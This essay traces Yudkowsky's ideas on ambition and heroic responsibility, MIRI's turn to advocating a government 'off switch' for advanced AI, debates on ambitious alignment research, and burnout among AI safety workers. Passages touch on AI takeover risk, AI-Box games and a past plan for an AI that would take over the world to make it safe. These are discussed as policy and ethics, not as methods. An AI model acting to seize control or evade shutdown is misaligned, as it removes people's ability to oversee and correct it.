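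*Hero Licensing* is a supplement to Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which asks when you should think you may be able to do something unusually well. His answer depends on incentives. If a $20 bill has been on the floor of a busy station for a week, something must be wrong with it, because otherwise somebody would have picked it up. But if nobody gains by solving a problem, it may stay unsolved even though it isn't very hard. This can justify trying something that experts have neglected, though it doesn't show that you can do it.

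In his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called the book partly a "self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". Yudkowsky knew that people could misuse the argument, and warned in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World* that a sloppy thinker will find a broken system whenever they look for one and may end up dismissing what physicists know about the Higgs boson.

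### From Friendly AI to an off switch

Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked for years on the mathematics of making a powerful AI safe. By April 2022 he had lost hope that this work would succeed in time. He announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy in a post published on April Fools' Day, but its pessimism was serious. He proposed that people aim to improve humanity's odds of survival, however poor, and measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds. Doubling the odds therefore counts the same whether they start at 1:1,000 or 1:1, although the chance of survival rises by about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and about 17 in the second.

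In 2008 he had told people to accept nothing less than winning. Under the new measure, they could achieve something even if humanity lost, but their work earned dignity only if it improved humanity's odds.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky, sets out a different plan. After studying alignment for two decades, MIRI concluded that the field was nowhere near able to give a superintelligent AI the right goals, and that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail. It wanted a worldwide ban on building such systems. As a first step, it proposed that governments create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites, and preparing to shut that work down.

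This is consistent with intending to solve the problem, though it may look like giving up. Yudkowsky's aim was for humanity to survive, and someone who aims to win should drop a method that isn't working. MIRI expected alignment to take perhaps several generations of researchers, and the ban would give them time. Getting every major government to agree to the ban also looks impossible in his sense. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI acknowledged that its next projects would be unlike anything it had tried, which made them hard for outsiders to evaluate.

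The change also shows a limit to the earlier advice. Yudkowsky could lose two AI-Box games and recover within days, but MIRI argued that researchers would have to align a superintelligent AI on the first critical try, because a serious mistake could kill everyone. Determination can justify a long shot when failure would harm only the person who tries, but not when it would put everyone else at risk.

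MIRI also became much more willing to estimate the risk of extinction. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate humanity's chance of survival. In 2025 MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments took aggressive action soon. Critics who had once thought Yudkowsky too sure of success could now object to his certainty about disaster. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review of the book he and Soares published that year, argues that they were still reasoning from older assumptions, including a sudden jump in AI abilities.

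### Should a field praise brave failures?

In May 2026 Dan Braun, who works on interpretability (the study of how neural networks produce their outputs), wrote that he wished the typical AI safety researcher were much more ambitious. He thought jobs and funding pushed people towards less risky work. He praised the courage of those who had pursued ambitious research directions that didn't work out, including some that others could see were unlikely to succeed, as long as the work wasn't likely to do harm.

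Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he would rather praise work that had been a good bet when people began it, and he included the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) work in that. He thought interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall because it had taken talented people away from other work. He also thought the field's ambitious atmosphere had made its research substantially worse, and he wished researchers had turned to practical goals sooner or claimed progress more carefully. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had already concluded that the field's most ambitious hope, to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking, was probably dead.

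Braun answered that he had conflated two groups he admired, people who gave up money and prestige for work they thought valuable and people who took on fundamental problems. He gave the example of Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed like the human brain. Braun guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company. Shlegeris was glad that Byrnes did this work, but pointed out that Byrnes had funding for it. He agreed that jobs discouraged ambition but doubted that funding did. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. Others thought that newcomers should start with narrow questions, where they would soon find out if they were wrong, and Braun agreed that such work was valuable.

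Shlegeris is right that courage doesn't make a project worth doing, and a field that praises every brave failure will encourage bad bets. But most long shots fail even when they are worth taking, so praising only successes will discourage good bets. The fairest test is whether the project made sense given what people knew when they started, though that is hard to judge afterwards.

ARC's work suggests how a project can be ambitious without losing touch with the evidence. ARC plans to explain the behaviour of neural networks and use the explanations to detect misalignment, a plan its executive director called "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. But the plan produces results that people can check along the way. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, more efficiently than running the network on many random inputs. This is far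 from detecting misalignment in a frontier model, but it gives ARC an attack in Hamming's sense. Checkable results also guard against the carelessness that Shlegeris saw in interpretability, where researchers had the ambition Yudkowsky recommended but sometimes forgot his warning to keep the obstacles in view.

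## Heroic responsibility and burnout

Yudkowsky's advice about impossible problems applies to someone who has already taken on a problem. In his fiction, he made the stronger demand that you secure the outcome even when the problem is officially someone else's.

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky serialised online from 2010 to 2015, Harry has a scientific education. In chapter 75, he and Hermione argue about bullying at their school. Hermione thinks the responsible thing is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her handle it. Harry thinks this is only the usual sort of responsibility. Under what he calls heroic responsibility, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." Following the rules or trying your best is no excuse, and the job isn't finished until the other girls are permanently safe.

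Someone who reports a problem through the proper procedure has usually done their ordinary duty, even if nothing happens next, but heroic responsibility lasts until somebody solves the problem. It also differs from Hamming's courage, since you can take heroic responsibility while expecting to fail, and Hamming never blamed anyone for leaving a problem alone when they had no way to attack it.

### The car dealership

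A 2025 post on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, illustrates heroic responsibility with the owner of a car dealership that has sold a car with a faulty part. The sales department passes the complaint to the legal department, which passes it to the garage, which can't find a replacement and passes it back. The owner has to deal with it because it is nobody else's job. Then an employee fails to send out advertisements on some days, and the owner has to get him to do it or find someone who will. Finally, an outside agency fails in the same way, and the owner has to find a way through its bureaucracy. The owner has less power at each step but is just as responsible, because the dealership still needs the advertisements.

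Several readers thought this was a poor example, since a business owner is responsible in the ordinary sense too. A better one was an intern in the legal department who notices the complaint being passed around and persuades the department heads to decide who will handle it. Another was E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s. He noticed that ships were taking guns and manacles to the Congo and returning with rubber. He worked out that people there were being robbed at gunpoint and campaigned to stop it, though none of this was his job.

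### When five people take responsibility

Suppose five people notice a dropped task that any of them could do. If each acts with probability 0.2, independently of the others, somebody does it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If they all take heroic responsibility and each acts with probability 0.9, the task stays undone one time in 100,000. But 4.5 people do it on average, and the chance that exactly one does falls from 41% to less than 0.1%.

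The extra effort is worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. Suppose each attempt takes 1 unit of effort. If completing the task is worth 100 units, the group's average net gain is about 66 when each person acts with probability 0.2, and about 95 when each acts with probability 0.9. If the task is worth only 10, the gains are 5.7 and 5.5, so the group is slightly worse off for trying harder. It would do worse still if people undid each other's work.

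Most of the waste disappears if people check before they act. Suppose one person owns the task and does it with probability 0.9. A second person checks later and, if the task is still undone, does it with probability 0.9. The two of them then get it done 99% of the time, with slightly less than one attempt on average, plus the effort of checking.

A critic of Harry's speech proposed a similar plan, which was to tell McGonagall, watch what happens, and escalate if the bullying continues. A defender replied that this was an excellent example of heroic responsibility, because nothing in Harry's rule forbids asking for help. That reading is sensible, but the critic had a point, because people who are told to get the job done no matter what often think they're supposed to do it themselves.

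Harry also mixes a rule for acting with a belief about blame. Five people can all follow the rule "make sure somebody fixes this", but if they all fail, they can't each deserve all the blame. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, would assign each person a fifth of the blame, because their positions are identical. Someone who believes the whole failure was theirs is mistaken, and they don't need that belief to follow the rule.

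### A nurse's objection

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, an intensive care nurse in Canada, asked in a 2014 essay how heroic responsibility could work in a hospital. She quoted Scott Alexander's description of his medical training, in which a specialist orders a scan without knowing how the machine works, a technician performs it with little idea why, a pharmacist works out the dose without knowing the diagnosis, and somehow the patient improves. She predicted that if average people under average conditions adopted heroic responsibility, they would interfere with each other's work and 99% of them would quit a year later.

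In the discussion that followed, she described a 600-pound patient in heart failure. Larger drug doses might clear his lungs but could destroy his kidneys, and a ventilator could keep him in hospital for six months. The doctor had a good reason to wait, and she wasn't sure she and the doctor disagreed much. A nurse who felt wholly responsible for such a patient might keep fighting a reasonable decision that the doctor was better trained to make.

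Defenders replied that heroic responsibility extends to the hospital as a whole, so a nurse who helps one patient by disrupting everyone else's work isn't following it. This answers the objection in principle, but the nurse must then judge how an action will affect a system that no one person fully understands. Another commenter worried that if everyone was responsible for preventing Alice's mistake, the hospital could hardly blame her without also blaming Bob for failing to stop her. A hospital can avoid much of this by giving every nurse the right to challenge an unsafe decision while keeping it clear who makes the decision.

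Dixon-Luinenburg decided not to recommend the idea to her colleagues because she thought they would feel insulted or burn out. In *The Importance of Sidekicks*, which she published soon afterwards, she compared herself to Samwise, who helps Frodo complete his quest in *The Lord of the Rings*. She suspected that the rationalist community's focus on heroes drove away people who wanted to support someone else's work, and she had considered leaving for that reason. Yudkowsky endorsed the essay and apologised for any part he had played in this.

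Someone in a supporting role can still take responsibility for the result. Sarah Constantin, whom the essay quotes, pointed out that Sam stands up to Frodo and makes sure the mission succeeds even when Frodo is failing at it. But another commenter feared that people who saw themselves as heroes would exploit those who saw themselves as sidekicks. That risk is lower when the supporter is free to leave.

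### Guilt, and where responsibility stops

One critic who had an anxiety disorder said that anxious people already blame themselves for things they can't control, so telling them that everything is their fault can't help them decide what to do. A defender who was also prone to anxiety had found that trusting institutions to take care of problems brought constant disappointment, and that looking for ways to get results helped. But the defender also thought that taking on too much responsibility was itself irresponsible, a point Harry's speech doesn't mention.

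Another person described a friend who threatened suicide and blamed them in advance for not helping enough. They found heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that situation, and their only way out was to say that the friend had to fix her own life. Someone asked whether responsibility still counts as heroic when another person forces it on you. The reply was that Harry allows no excuses, so he can't allow that one either. This is a correct reading of the speech and a good reason not to take the speech literally.

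Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, raised the more general difficulty that nobody is going to solve most of the world's problems, so if every unsolved problem becomes your job, you have infinitely many jobs. Others answered that you choose which problems to take on, and heroic responsibility then covers every part of those problems. A dealer who takes responsibility for a business doesn't become responsible for the whole world. *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the rationalist winter gathering Secular Solstice, expresses admiration for people who decide to fix a problem themselves, but also asks whether somebody really has to.

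Heroic responsibility is much more reasonable when it applies only to problems a person has chosen. This limit offers less relief to someone who has chosen to prevent human extinction, because almost every part of that problem is beyond one person's control.

### Did it encourage the AI race?

Wei Dai also argued that heroic responsibility, or an equivalent idea reached independently, was contributing to the race between AI companies. Each company could tell itself that it was saving the world and was therefore justified in imposing a dangerous technology on people who had never agreed to it. The same reasoning seemed to justify Sam Altman's fight against the OpenAI board when it tried to remove him in 2023.

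Heroic responsibility is no guide to which outcomes are good. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* gives the examples of Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden, who each took on an enormous task that nobody had assigned him. Even well-intentioned people can do harm. Suppose five groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful project would help the world. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. Independent initiative is useful for a dropped task because only one attempt has to succeed, but it is dangerous here because any one group's mistake can cause the harm.

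Defenders of the idea made three main replies. The first was that the heads of AI companies mostly want power, which is different from taking responsibility. They argued that people who care about a problem stay with it and turn down power they don't need, while people who want power move to whatever brings more of it. The second was that Yudkowsky has always told people to keep to moral rules even when the stakes are high, so anyone who uses the idea to excuse wrongdoing has misunderstood it. The third was that bad people will ignore warnings about the idea, so good people gain nothing by giving it up.

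Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky had once planned to build an AI that would take over the world and make it safe. Dai argued that if even Yudkowsky could misapply heroic responsibility, others would too, and that society already had better protections, such as boards and courts. Praising people who get the job done regardless makes it harder to criticise those who ignore such limits.

There is good evidence that this kind of reasoning influenced OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman later said that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But he may have meant Yudkowsky's arguments about the importance of AI, and people had justified arms races in similar terms long before Harry's speech. Wei Dai is probably right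 about the reasoning, but there is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky's version of it made much difference.

### Responsibility without power

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by work. In a LessWrong discussion of burnout among effective altruists, who try to find and use the best ways of helping others, one commenter blamed a mismatch between responsibility and power, arguing that the more responsible people feel for an outcome, the more power they need to avoid feeling that their efforts are pointless. The commenter strongly supported heroic responsibility, but warned that it can break people who haven't accepted failure as part of life.

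Occupational research partly supports this. In 1979 Robert Karasek used surveys of Swedish and American workers to show that strain was greatest among those with heavy demands and little say over their work. In 2017 Gunnar Aronsson and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of burnout and found moderately strong evidence that control over one's job protects against exhaustion, and more limited evidence that heavy demands increase it.

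The commenter's claim is more specific because it implies that responsibility does the most harm when people lack power. In a 2010 review, Jan Häusser and colleagues found that demands and control usually had separate effects on wellbeing, with much weaker evidence that control reduces the harm from demands. The studies they reviewed also measured control over tasks, such as deciding how to do them. An alignment researcher may choose their own hours and projects and still have almost no influence over whether AI turns out well, and we can learn little from research on ordinary jobs about how that affects people.

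Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking, talked to Rodriguez (2026) on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about a survey of people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of those, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt and 68% difficulty switching off from work, and about 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and chronic strain was more typical. The sample was small, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer.

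These figures may reflect ordinary career pressures more than the burden of saving the world. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. AI safety has more money than most academic fields, but many of its jobs are insecure. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting only a few months. Fellows then have to apply for something else, and telling them to feel less responsible wouldn't solve that problem.

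Personal accounts describe more serious harm. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that colleagues around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality thought AI might soon destroy the world and that very few people could prevent it. She said a culture of secrecy made these fears hard to discuss. She had a psychotic episode in 2017. People who knew the community disagreed about how much the organisations were to blame. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed people from several of the community's most troubled groups for a 2025 article in *Asterisk*. Brennan thought part of the attraction was the promise of joining a small elite that would shape humanity's future.

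Taylor and Brennan show how a sense of enormous responsibility can become part of a crisis, especially when people are cut off from outsiders. We can't judge from their accounts how often this happens, because people who feel just as responsible and stay well rarely write about it.

### Hamming's ulcers

When asked about stress in 1986, Hamming said he had had "incipient ulcers" for most of his years at Bell Labs. His health improved after he moved to the Naval Postgraduate School and took things easier. He thought anyone who wanted to be a great scientist had to put up with stress, and that the alternative was to lead a nice life.

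Hamming may have been wrong about what caused his ulcers, since doctors now attribute most ulcers to a bacterium or to painkillers. His broader claim about stress is also doubtful. He knew many scientists who worked under pressure, but stress may have come with ambitious jobs without helping anyone do them. Even Shannon seems to have worked largely for pleasure. Hamming's advice could also do harm if it led researchers to treat exhaustion as a sign that they were working hard enough, because exhausted people often do worse work.

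### Replacing guilt

Nate Soares proposed a remedy in "Replacing Guilt", a series of essays from the mid-2010s. He thought guilt could be useful as a threat that keeps people from doing things they would regret. But if someone feels guilty every week, the threat is punishing them without changing what they do. Soares advised them to treat a repeated failure as information. A researcher who keeps wasting evenings could ask what sets it off, change one thing, and see what happens.

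Soares also wanted people to stop treating their goals as obligations. They should ask what they would do if nobody were forcing them, and then do it because they care about the result. They should decide how good a piece of work needs to be and spend no more effort than that requires. They also don't have to feel grim because the world is grim, since feeling that way doesn't help anyone. He still asked for great effort on important problems, so in effect he kept Harry's rule for acting but dropped the belief about blame.

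No published trial seems to have tested the essays, but there is some evidence that people can be kinder to themselves without becoming lazy. In a 2012 study, Juliana Breines and Serena Chen gave students a difficult vocabulary test and then encouraged some of them to be compassionate towards themselves about it. Those students spent longer studying for a second test than students who got a boost to their self-esteem or no encouragement. In 2019 Madeleine Ferrari and colleagues combined 27 randomised trials of self-compassion programmes and found that the programmes reduced stress, depression and self-criticism. They involved exercises and often a teacher, so reading essays alone may do less.

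Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy for ambitious altruists, says its own results suggest a gain of four to eight productive hours a week, but those results are for its programme, not Soares's essays. A fairly simple way to test the essays would be to give them to half of a group of researchers now and to the other half six months later, then compare how exhausted the two halves are and how much good work they have done.
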